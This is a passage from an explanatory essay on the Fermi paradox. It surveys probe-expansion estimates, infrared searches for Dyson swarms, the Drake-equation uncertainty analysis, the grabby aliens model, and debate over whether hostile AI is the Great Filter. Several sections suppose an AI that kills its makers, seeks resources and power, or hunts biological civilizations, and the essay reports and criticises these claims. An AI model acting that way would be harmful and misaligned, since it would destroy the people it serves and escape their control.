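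The estimates use well-established physics (the Sun's output, the mass of Mercury, the energy released by fission and fusion, and the rocket equation), but most of the machinery they assume is unproven. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, at 500 tonnes or at 30 grams, and nobody has launched anything bigger than a particle at half the speed of light. Fusion and antimatter rockets don't exist, and the probe's rocket would have to start after millions or billions of years of coasting.

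Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency were the most vulnerable. They assumed that a fission rocket could burn 90% of its uranium. If it burned only half, the probe would have to weigh about 100 times as much, but launching the fleet would still take only about two days of the Sun's output. They also warned that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. That is right for the fastest probes, since R, the number of probes needed per galaxy, would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. But the same formula gives at most about 1,000 per galaxy for the slower probes, so dust seems to limit the speed of expansion more than its extent.

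If people could send probes to other galaxies, so could other civilizations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of light speed and with a five-billion-year start, the number is 388 million. Hart had to explain why nobody had come from within one galaxy, but any explanation now has to cover millions of them, which is harder for a late filter in particular. Armstrong and Sandberg granted that the technologies involved, including AI, might be inherently risky. But disaster would have to strike practically every civilization before its first launch, which could come as little as a few decades after it acquired the dangerous technology.

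The same paper weakens the claim that we would see such an expansion. A probe that reached the Milky Way could enclose a single star, or put small collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, and use the energy it collected to send probes to every other star. We probably wouldn't notice one enclosed star in a distant galaxy, or the brief flash of a probe slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that taking over the universe in secret would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, a possibility that a 2026 proposal about quiet AI expansion takes much further. Their calculation makes it more surprising that nobody is using our solar system, but whether we would see machines elsewhere depends on how much energy they use once they arrive.

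### Waste heat from galaxies

A paperclip maker would use a great deal of energy and could not hide all of it. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization that surrounded its star with a swarm of energy collectors, now called a Dyson sphere, would have to radiate the energy as heat. The star would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. If machines enclosed most of the stars in a galaxy, the whole galaxy would change in the same way.

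*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for waste heat from civilizations in about 100,000 galaxies, using infrared images from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky. It found no galaxy in which more than 85% of the starlight could be being turned into waste heat. In 50 galaxies the figure could be above 50%, but dust warmed by young stars has the same effect, and at least one of the 50, Arp 220, is a well-known merging galaxy. The search would have detected an AI that used nearly all of its galaxy's starlight, but would have missed one that used a third. To remove stars from the sample, Griffith and colleagues also discarded many elliptical galaxies, which contain so little dust that waste heat equal to even a few per cent of their starlight would stand out.

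Two searches from 2026 were sensitive to lower levels of waste heat. In January, Huang, Tao and Zhang published *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, which used data on 19,617 nearby galaxies. To get an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat, they counted all of its infrared light as waste heat. They concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies, or about one in 6,200, turn an amount of starlight equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's into heat at room temperature.

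This limit is weaker than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues first removed galaxies that looked like sites of intense star formation or a feeding black hole. They acknowledge that a galaxy full of collectors would look like that too, but answer that the limit barely changes when they put these galaxies back. However, their method counts only galaxies faint enough in infrared to rule out waste heat above the chosen level. So even with the removed galaxies put back, the calculation leaves out the suspiciously bright ones, which are where the machines would be.

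Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, avoided this problem by modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together. Ordinary dust reddens starlight and usually comes with young stars, whereas a swarm of collectors only dims the starlight. Measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared can often distinguish the two. Curtis and colleagues tested this by adding the signal of an imaginary swarm, at various strengths, to the data for 129 real galaxies. They could detect swarms that took 4% to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies where few stars are forming, and about 20% in spirals. They found no sign of a real swarm in any of the 129 galaxies.

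This precision required a small sample, so Curtis and colleagues can say only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms capturing a quarter of the starlight. Their method is also much less sensitive to swarms colder than about 100 degrees above absolute zero, and it has trouble with galaxies whose central black hole is surrounded by hot dust. An advanced civilization might well want to use such a black hole as a power source.

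Running very cold machines would not always hide an expanding AI. In 2016, Lacki searched about three million galaxies for any enclosed in screens barely warmer than the background of space and found none, but he could only have detected galaxies that were completely enclosed. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), radio surveys show that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies contains transmitters with the power of a whole galaxy. That is a strict limit, but it's hard to see why a superintelligence would use a galaxy's energy for broadcasting.

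Even the best of these searches can detect only energy use about 20 orders of magnitude greater than humanity's. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer using their method in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours. That astronomer could be confident of detecting us only once we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years of the Sun.

Surveys of other galaxies are also a poor test for the machines that Armstrong and Sandberg described. The galaxies in Huang and colleagues' sample are typically about 270 million light-years away. As with expansion inside the Milky Way, faster probes would give us less warning. From that distance, we would have 270 million years if they travelled at half the speed of light, but less than three million at 99%. A survey would therefore hardly ever catch the fastest AIs. The surveys are evidence against an AI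 that consumes its own galaxy and leaves it slowly or never. The main evidence against faster ones is that the Sun and the Earth are still in their natural state.

### Seven odd stars

Astronomers have also searched for individual stars with collectors around them. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) reported seven candidates among five million stars within about 1,000 light-years. All seven are red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up most of the galaxy. Each seemed to give off too much infrared, as if collectors at 100 to 275 degrees above absolute zero were absorbing 7% to 17% of its light. In the third paper in the series, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three weaker candidates and found nothing unusual about the stars themselves. The stars whose spectra they examined did not look young, which is evidence against the obvious natural explanation,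 a disc of dust left over from a star's formation.

The infrared came from another source, at least in the cases that astronomers have settled. WISE's images are so blurred that a star and a galaxy far behind it can merge into a single point. Within weeks of the announcement, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) reported in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* that they had found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Red dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, which suggests that the radio waves came from background objects. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) used sharper radio images to place that candidate's radio source more than five arcseconds from the star and identify it as a feeding black hole in a distant galaxy.

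Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope for the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper. Each star has a dusty galaxy billions of light-years behind it, about one arcsecond away in the sky, and the extra infrared comes from that galaxy. A swarm of collectors would have appeared within a hundredth of an arcsecond of the star.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the remaining candidates against older images. They found strong evidence of a background galaxy for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous evidence for F and two of the later additions. They found no clear sign of one for candidate I, but this is only weak evidence that no galaxy is there. The same method also missed the galaxy that the Webb telescope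 then showed at D. The candidates were chosen from five million stars, so a one-in-a-million coincidence should occur about five times.

If all the candidates are ruled out, we will have learned that swarms like these are very rare among five million nearby stars, but the Milky Way has at least 20,000 times as many stars. The search would also miss a swarm too cold to glow at the wavelengths WISE used, or a few collectors that took a tiny fraction of their star's light, which is all Armstrong and Sandberg's quiet probes would need.

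### Colonies that stall and machines that break

Expansion may also start but never reach Earth. In 1998 the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis borrowed a model from percolation theory, the mathematics of how liquids seep through porous material. In his model a colony can reach only a few neighbouring stars. Each colony founds others with probability p, and otherwise never does. On a cubic grid, where every star has six neighbours, every expansion dies out after a limited number of colonies if p is below about 31%. Above that threshold, expansion can continue forever but leaves empty pockets surrounded by colonies that don't found others. Earth could be in such a pocket.

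This explanation is better than most that rely on behaviour, because it doesn't require everyone to behave alike, but it suits biological colonists better than machines. Landis's colonies decide independently, whereas copies of an AI with a fixed goal should all make the same decision, which puts p close to either zero or one. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would also fly directly to their targets, so they could reach everything in one or two generations without depending on a long chain of colonies. Stars also move relative to one another, which brings new ones within range of colonies that had run out of neighbours. Curtis and colleagues cite simulations in which technology spreads throughout a galaxy within about 100 million years, even when ships have a short range and colonies seldom launch them. And if p is above the threshold, much of the galaxy outside our pocket should be full of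 colonies, so we would still need to explain why we don't see them.

Probes might also break down on the way. No spacecraft has worked for even a century, and a probe from the Andromeda galaxy would need five million years to get here at half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated losses from dust but not from ageing, and assumed that an inert probe would stay intact. They accepted that there might be a fundamental limit on how long a machine can last, but replied that such a limit would have to apply to everything that any species ever invents.

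Sending more probes could make up for random failures. If only one fusion probe in a thousand still worked on arrival, sending a thousand times as many would take 250 days of sunlight instead of six hours. Sending more would not help if they all wore out in the same way after a million years. That limit would stop probes from other galaxies reaching us, but not probes from our own, where even the slow rockets of Tipler's day could get from one star to the next in well under a million years. It would therefore leave Hart's original puzzle unsolved.

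### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Armstrong, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilizations might be present but inactive because they are waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the sleep in which some animals pass a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now about three degrees above absolute zero, and in the very distant future it will be around 10³⁰ times colder. A civilization that cares mostly about computation could therefore do up to 10³⁰ times as much with the same energy if it waited. This would be true for any civilization that wants to compute, so it could explain why so many different civilizations behave alike.

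In 2019 Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel replied that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong. When a computer erases a bit, it has to move some disorder into something else. The hypothesis assumes that the disorder must go into the background of space, which takes less energy when the background is cold. But the universe today is full of matter far from maximum disorder. A computer can move one bit of disorder into that matter for every bit it erases, whatever the temperature of space, so it gains nothing by waiting.

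This removes the main reason to sleep. Even with that reason, the hypothesis would have trouble explaining the silence. A civilization saving its resources for later has to stop others from taking them, and the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying distant galaxies out of its reach, so it would have good reason to gather and guard matter before sleeping. It might leave the stars burning, because fusion releases less than 1% of the energy in matter, but an AI with rivals could hardly risk doing nothing at all.

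### Traces in the solar system

If quiet probes are possible, the best place to look for them may be our own solar system. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) examines what traces a probe would leave if it stopped here to copy itself. Mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. The Moon would be a better place for a factory, and a probe could build simple nuclear reactors there from local materials. The reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium, which future lunar missions could look for. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried an artefact on the Moon in return for the resources it took, where only a technologically advanced species would find it. The artefact could perhaps be a machine that can build anything.

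The isotopes are a better guide than the gift, because they follow from what a probe would need to do, while the gift depends on a guess about how it would choose to behave. Hart's Fact A is strong evidence against machines that take everything, which would have left us no Earth to live on. It is much weaker evidence against a probe that built a few copies of itself on the Moon a billion years ago and left, because hardly anyone has looked for traces of one.

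## Probability models of an empty sky, 2018 to 2022

An empty sky is puzzling only if we expect to see aliens, and two papers changed what the rationalist community expected. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that scientists know so little about how life begins that an empty universe should not surprise us. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a universe in which aliens already occupy nearly half of space, but we see none of them because they arrive soon after their light does.

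### Why best guesses mislead

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake listed the factors that determine how many civilizations in the Milky Way we could detect today. The Drake equation multiplies them:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars that have planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species become detectable. The product of these factors is the number of new civilizations per year. Multiplying it by L, the number of years a civilization stays detectable, gives the number that exist at any one time.

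Astronomers have measured the first few factors in the Drake equation reasonably well, but nobody has measured the rest. People usually put in a best guess for each factor and multiply them. If the answer is thousands or millions of civilizations, the lack of any signal from them looks like a paradox.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrated this problem with an invented example. Suppose nine factors determine whether a star produces a civilization, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion, or 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If every star had exactly this chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

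But we don't know that the chance is one in a billion. Sandberg and colleagues had a computer repeatedly draw each of the nine factors at random from its range and multiply them. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs. A few low factors are enough to do this. If three of the nine are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 0.1. The average over all the runs is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it. The median is about nine, and fewer than one run in five gives 100 or more.

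Multiplying best guesses gives the right average number of civilizations, but we shouldn't expect our own galaxy to resemble that average. Scott Alexander explained this to the rationalist community in *SSC Journal Club* (2018) with a simpler case. God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads, or none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody who finds an empty universe should call it a paradox, because the coin simply landed tails.

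### How much depends on the origin of life

Sandberg and colleagues then gave each factor in the Drake equation a range that reflected what scientists know about it. For L, the range ran from 100 years to ten billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The widest range was for the rate at which life begins, with a middle value of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. It was this wide because chemistry may make life almost inevitable on a warm, wet planet, or life may depend on a molecule so unlikely to assemble by chance that it has formed only once in a region far larger than the observable universe.

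These ranges give an average of about 27 million civilizations in our galaxy, but a median of only about 0.3. Even without evidence from observing the sky, they imply a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Once Sandberg and colleagues took the sky's silence into account, the first figure rose to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low figures come from treating the silence as a failed search of a small sample of stars, and the high ones from assuming that civilizations tend to settle their whole galaxy.

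The 38% comes entirely from the uncertainty about how life begins. If life began on every habitable planet and the other ranges stayed the same, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way would fall to about 10%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall to zero. This is because even with every other factor at its lowest value, there would be one civilization per 100,000 galaxies, and there are at least a hundred billion galaxies.

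Nobody has shown that 50 orders of magnitude is the right standard deviation. With 100, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would be about 44%, which is close to the result for 50, but with 10 it would be only about 7%. A wide range still seems more defensible than a narrow one, because narrowing it requires evidence about how easily life starts, and we know of only one case. Finding a second, independent origin of life on Mars would provide such evidence and bring the paradox back.

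### Weak evidence for a late filter

If the universe was quite likely to be empty anyway, we can learn little from its emptiness about what happens to civilizations. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a late filter that stops practically every civilization, which would make silence certain. Without such a filter, the chance of silence is still at least 38%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, and their estimate of the chance of a late filter should rise to 23% at most. For someone who thought the chance of silence without a late filter was only 0.1%, the ratio would be 1,000, and the same 10% estimate should rise to 99%.

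This limit applies to every kind of late filter, including an AI that kills its makers and then does not spread into space. The silence should change our estimates most where we know least, so it mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins. It has much less effect on L, the factor that a late catastrophe would reduce.

The probability that Sandberg and colleagues gave to an empty universe offers little reassurance to people who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA). SIA favours worlds with many civilizations like ours, so it removes most of that probability and makes a late filter the more likely explanation again.

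Sandberg and colleagues showed that we had no good reason to expect other civilizations, but they left open whether any exist. Some readers went too far and thought the paper had settled the matter. One LessWrong commenter, for example, wrote that most further discussion of the paradox was what-if fiction, and considered keeping the comment as a template for replying to future posts.

### Grabby aliens

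Hanson and colleagues considered only aliens that would be hard to overlook, which they call "grabby" civilizations. A grabby civilization expands fast, keeps the territory it takes, and visibly changes it. It stops only where it meets another grabby civilization, and no civilization like ours can arise on its territory. Hanson and colleagues call all other civilizations "quiet".

The grabby aliens model assumes that the chance of a grabby civilization starting in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, and that all such civilizations expand at the same speed. The three unknowns are k, n and the expansion speed.

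| Parameter | What it determines | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | How steeply the chance rises with time | The timing of events in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| k | When grabby civilizations typically start | Humanity's own date | Within a factor of about two |
| Speed | How fast they expand | We see none of them | Over half the speed of light |

The value of n comes from the hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing n hard steps rises as the nth power of the time available. Hanson and colleagues took Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years. If it contains e hard steps, the wait for each step and the time left after the last one should each average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson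 and colleagues chose six as a cautious middle value.

To estimate k, they treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. They use an analogy to answer the objection that humanity may never become grabby. A person on a strange planet might see from how things bounce and move that a jump there would reach 1.3 metres instead of the usual half a metre. That person could infer, without jumping, that gravity is about as strong as on Mars. The analogy holds if civilizations that might become grabby appear at the same times as those that do.

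Hanson and colleagues then simulated the result by scattering up to 100 million possible starting points at random through a box of space, with dates that followed the power law. They worked forward from the earliest, deleted every starting point that an older civilization would already have reached, and treated the remaining points as the grabby civilizations.

### Why nobody is in view

The third parameter, speed, depends on a selection effect that is easy to calculate with a formula from Olson and Ord, who use a similar model. Light that set out on a given date has had time to reach us from a certain region. Aliens who set out on the same date at a fraction v of the speed of light could have reached us from only v³ of that region's volume.

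If grabby civilizations expand at a third of light speed, they would already have reached us from only 4% of the places and times where we could see them start. We would therefore have a clear view of almost any slow expansion whose light had reached us, and Hanson and colleagues calculate that it would usually look much larger than the full moon. The share rises to 73% at 90% of light speed and to 97% at 99%. In most cases where we could otherwise see such fast expansion, the aliens would already have arrived, and humans would not be here to see it. Since we see no grabby civilizations, they are either very rare or fast.

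The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the model for a general audience in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, and acknowledged that a reader, Daniel Varga, had proposed the basic idea in a comment on his blog in 2008. LessWrong commenters also used the idea in 2012, and met the objection that fast machines would have filled the galaxy billions of years ago. Hanson and colleagues answer that if n is six, the chance that a grabby civilization had started in a given region by the time the universe was half its present age is only 1/64 of the chance by now, so most expansions are recent.

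"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) estimates that grabby civilizations now hold 40% to 50% of the universe. It estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which puts neighbouring starting points roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. In the paper's simulations, grabby civilizations occupy between a third and a half of the universe at the average date when one starts, whatever the value of k, the constant that sets how quickly they appear. The estimate of the share already taken assumes that humanity's date is typical of those starting dates.

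These estimates imply a smaller Great Filter. In 1998 Hanson reasoned that the visible universe had produced at most about one expansion that could have reached us. Under the new estimates, a volume of that size would eventually contain tens of thousands to millions of grabby civilizations, most of which started too late to have reached us yet. That is still far too few to expect one in our galaxy.

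Quiet civilizations could be more common than grabby ones, so Hanson and colleagues estimated how many there would have to be per grabby civilization for us to expect to find any. They assumed that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. The ratio would have to exceed 1,000 to one for us to expect even one active quiet civilization anywhere whose light is reaching us now. It would have to exceed 10,000 to one for us to expect that one ever existed in our galaxy, and ten million to one for us to expect one active there today.

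Anyone who thinks humanity has a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of expanding should therefore believe that we are probably the only civilization that has ever existed in the Milky Way. This puts numbers on Hanson's old warning that a radio signal would be bad news. A signal from an ordinary civilization in our galaxy would suggest that fewer than one in ten million such civilizations ever become grabby.

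### Where a superintelligence fits

The mathematics is the same no matter who does the expanding. A superintelligence that destroys its makers and then spreads from star to star is a grabby civilization by definition. As in Grace's argument, we therefore can't infer from the empty sky whether our own AI will be safe.

Hanson and colleagues treat a high ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones as bad for humanity's prospects, because it means that few civilizations manage to expand. But a low ratio is good news only if the species that founded the grabby civilizations are still alive. When an AI kills everyone in its civilization, that civilization still counts as grabby if the AI spreads, and as quiet if it stays at home.

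The model also weakens Hanson's 2010 dismissal of hostile AI, which was that we would see the paperclips. In the universe the model describes, paperclips could fill nearly half of space without our seeing any. But AI would still not explain the silence, which in the model comes from expansions being rare, mostly recent and very fast.

### The argument from earliness

Hanson and colleagues' main argument for grabby civilizations is that humanity seems to have appeared too early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. If planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, almost all civilizations should appear there in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that over 99% of advanced life should appear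 after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Grabby civilizations would explain why we appear so early. Once they have taken all the space, no new civilization can arise under an empty sky, so any civilization in our position has to be early. Other explanations usually require small stars to be unsuitable for life. Hanson and colleagues think this requirement assumes that life elsewhere must follow much the same path as life on Earth.

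Aaronson pointed out that if grabby civilizations are going to fill the universe, far more people will live in them than ever lived before them, so it is odd that we are not among those people. Hanson takes it as given that our experience is human and tries to explain everything else from there. In anthropic reasoning, this is the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with a reference class that leaves out everyone who lives in a grabby civilization.

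### The same model under other principles

Olson and Ord reached the opposite conclusion about speed, since under SIA someone undecided between 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% confident of the slower figure. But if the aliens are slow and common, we should see many of them, and the failure to see any counts in the other direction. If a survey could detect a fraction s of all visible expansions and finds none, the initial probability of each speed v must be divided by

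v³ + s(1 − v³)

A survey that detected a tenth of them would reduce the 99.9% to about 88%, and one that detected half would reduce it to 63%. A perfect survey would exactly cancel the effect of SIA and leave the person undecided again. Olson and Ord did not estimate how good current surveys are, and even the best would miss an expansion that uses very little of a galaxy's starlight.

No survey can do the same for the pessimism about survival, because finding nothing lowers the estimate of how many civilizations appear but doesn't change the estimate of what fraction of them expand. In Olson and Ord's model, only humanity's own successful expansion to other stars would cancel the effect of SIA on that fraction.

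In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model with eight uncertain parameters, work he began on a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He ran the model under several principles to ask whether grabby civilizations exist in the part of the universe our descendants could reach.

| Principle | Cook's answer |
|---|---|
| SIA | Almost certainly, and many of them |
| SSA, compared only with civilizations like ours | Probably not (about 85% confident) |
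| The same, if planets of long-lived stars are certainly habitable | Most likely |
| Choose for all your copies, to maximize total welfare | Act as if there almost certainly are |
| Choose for all your copies, to maximize average welfare | Act as if there probably are not |

The second row is the important one because Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues used its principle without saying so. They had concluded that grabby civilizations are on their way, but he found that they probably are not. Under SIA, he agreed that such civilizations exist but also found Grace's pessimistic result that few civilizations like ours become grabby. In the simulated world that best fitted the evidence, only about 2.5% do. Grabby civilizations in that world already hold 22% of the universe, and the chance that we will see one in the next hundred years is 1 in 20 million.

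Cook's definition of a grabby civilization included an AI that kills its makers and expands. He thought his results mattered most for the design of advanced AI, because values or commitments fixed in such a system now might determine whether it fights or trades with whatever it meets hundreds of millions of years later.

### Are we really early?

Cook argued that Hanson and colleagues compared humanity with two different groups. When they worked out the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, they assumed we are typical of civilizations on planets that last about as long as ours. When they concluded that we are early, they compared us with civilizations on all planets, including planets that last for trillions of years.

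Most of the puzzle of why we seem so early disappears if we consider the same set of planets throughout the argument. If we consider only planets like Earth, six hard steps are plausible, but we are not very early, because such planets will stop producing civilizations within about 50 billion years, after star formation ends. If we consider all planets, our appearance on a short-lived one is strong evidence that hard steps are few or that long-lived planets are barren.

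Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook was repeating the choice Hanson and his co-authors had offered. People can explain when humanity appeared by few hard steps, short-lived planets or a deadline, and Hanson said Cook had shown only that anyone who leaves out the deadline must accept one of the other two. He also objected to Cook's starting assumption about the longest time any planet stays habitable, which had a middle estimate of about ten billion years. Hanson put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years.

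Cook conceded that his starting estimates for the number of hard steps ignored evidence from biology, but he showed that a deadline solves less of the problem than Hanson suggested. Suppose the universe became habitable five billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill it at 20 billion years. A long-lived planet still has 15 billion years, three times as long as Earth. If a civilization requires six hard steps, that planet is about 700 (3⁶) times as likely as Earth to produce one, so it is still surprising that we live on a short-lived planet.

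Hanson is right that a deadline is a possible explanation, but Cook's calculation is a good reason to give it less weight than the paper did. The answer depends heavily on whether red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. Their flares may strip planets of air and water, although Hanson thinks ocean worlds would escape most of the problems. One of Cook's readers added that life near a small star may have less energy. If a planet lasts ten times as long but supports only a tenth as much biological activity, it has no advantage in completing hard steps.

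### Later criticism and revision

In 2024 Kipping criticized the model in a video for relying on unproven hard steps and on aliens that nobody could test for, since they travel too fast to be seen. He preferred to assume that red dwarfs are uninhabitable and that civilizations like ours almost never become grabby. Hanson answered in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that we can test the speed by finding out how fast our own ships can go. He added that if intelligence is as common as Kipping thinks, the chance of a civilization like ours becoming grabby must be extremely small, which would be very bad news for us, though Kipping does not seem worried by it. The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that travel near the speed of light would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replied that he had inferred the speed from the empty sky, not assumed it.

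The most serious challenge is to the hard steps. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared when they did because they had to wait for oxygen. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for such delays and acknowledged that long ones would lower n. If that wait took 3.9 billion of Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, the estimate based on the time Earth has left falls from about four hard steps to less than one. With n that low, humanity would look much less early, and many more expansions should have started long ago. The model would then need another reason why they have not reached us.

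Kipping published an alternative in 2026 that leaves out the hard steps. In his model, once the universe reaches a certain age, each galaxy has the same constant chance per year of launching an expansion. He argues for an early start because the star Kepler-444, which has five small planets, is about 11 billion years old. If expansions began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at almost the speed of light, about one launch per billion galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now.

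In this model the share of the universe already taken is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the number of expansions that would, on average, have reached a given galaxy by now. X is about 0.1 when the universe is a tenth full and about 7 when it is 99.9% full, so a launch rate only 65 times higher takes it from nearly empty to nearly full. The true rate could lie anywhere across dozens of orders of magnitude, so finding the universe half full would be a remarkable coincidence. Hanson and colleagues avoid this coincidence because civilizations like ours become more common in their model until the space runs out, so most of them appear while it is filling up. Avoiding the coincidence this way also depends on a fairly high n.

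*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) treats the grabby model as a possible way for most of the universe to be occupied while our surroundings are empty, but finds this in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild, since grabby civilizations are equally likely to start anywhere, and their territories would look fairly evenly spread if each were small compared with the visible universe.

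*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If it isn't, expanding civilizations could already be in our past light cone, and the empty sky would no longer be evidence that they expand quickly. We would still know that none has visibly taken over our surroundings, which limits how common they can be. Hanson and colleagues had considered a version of this earlier. They calculated that if alien territory looks only slightly different from untouched space, its borders should form long circular arcs across the sky that astronomers have not yet noticed.

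## AI as the filter returns, 2023 to 2026

In 2012, LessWrong readers struggled to name anyone who believed that hostile AI is the Great Filter. Believers have been easy to name since 2023, as academics have proposed the idea in papers, news sites have spread it, and LessWrong members have looked for versions that avoid the old objection. In June 2026, the economist Ben Golub said that AI doom is the filter, and Hanson and Sandberg disagreed.

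Anyone who claims that AI is the filter has to explain why it stops practically every civilization and why the machines then leave nothing for us to see. Explaining both is hard because the usual reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone are also reasons for expecting it to spread. A machine that would take Earth for its matter and energy would have the same reason to take the much larger supply elsewhere.

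### A rival that hunts

Bailey (2023) wrote *Could AI be the Great Filter?* for American intelligence officers. He chairs a department at the National Intelligence University, and he wanted his colleagues to pay more attention to disasters that have never happened. He arrived at AI by elimination. He argued that the filter is not early, because we should assume that Earth is a typical planet of its kind, so life and intelligence should be common. He considered natural disasters too rare, citing a 2019 estimate that their chance of wiping out humanity in any year is less than 1 in 14,000, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. He thought climate change was slow enough for a civilization to respond, and noted that humanity has already survived decades with nuclear weapons. That left newer technologies that are harder to control, above all AI.

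The first step fails because, as Bostrom pointed out in 2008, we would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets are. If the filter may be early, we need not look for it among future technologies. Bailey also uses the doomsday argument but makes an arithmetic error. His example has a quintillion people in humanity's long future, but his calculation uses 100 trillion, which makes the result too optimistic by a factor of 10,000.

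Bailey thinks AI would defeat nearly everyone because of the "second species argument", which he takes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An advanced AI would be a second intelligent species on its makers' planet, and the last such species to share Earth with humans, the Neanderthals, disappeared. Bailey also cites Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that machines with almost any goal would seek resources and power. If so, they should come into conflict with their makers on other planets too.

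But a machine that seeks resources has no reason to stop at one planet. Bailey suggests that the filter may be the AI offspring of the first species to build one, which now travels through space and destroys any biological competitors that reveal themselves. This version has an advantage over most others because it requires only one civilization to lose control of its AI, which can then destroy the others. Bailey never asks why a machine that seeks resources would leave the Sun and every other star we can see untouched while it waits for somebody to transmit. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that such hunters would do better if they also settled the systems they visited. Bailey cites that essay, along with works by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but shows no sign of knowing the objection that Grace raised in 2010.

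Bailey suggests a way to test his hypothesis that AI is the filter. Finding an artificial intelligence in space, with no sign of the species that made it, would support the hypothesis. By Bayes's rule, a search that finds none must then count against it, at least a little. He says only that there is no astrobiological evidence for the hypothesis yet.

Futurism's *Filter This*, a news story about the paper, described the Great Filter as a threat that wipes out intelligent life before it can make contact with others. This common description makes AI look like a much better candidate than it is, because Hanson's filter has to stop anything from spreading visibly through space, including whatever wiped out that life.

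Bailey concluded that governments should consider a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research. An economics discussion paper drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. It argued that humanity should speed up its own AI development because any advanced aliens we meet will probably be dangerous AIs.

### Losing the race to a second planet

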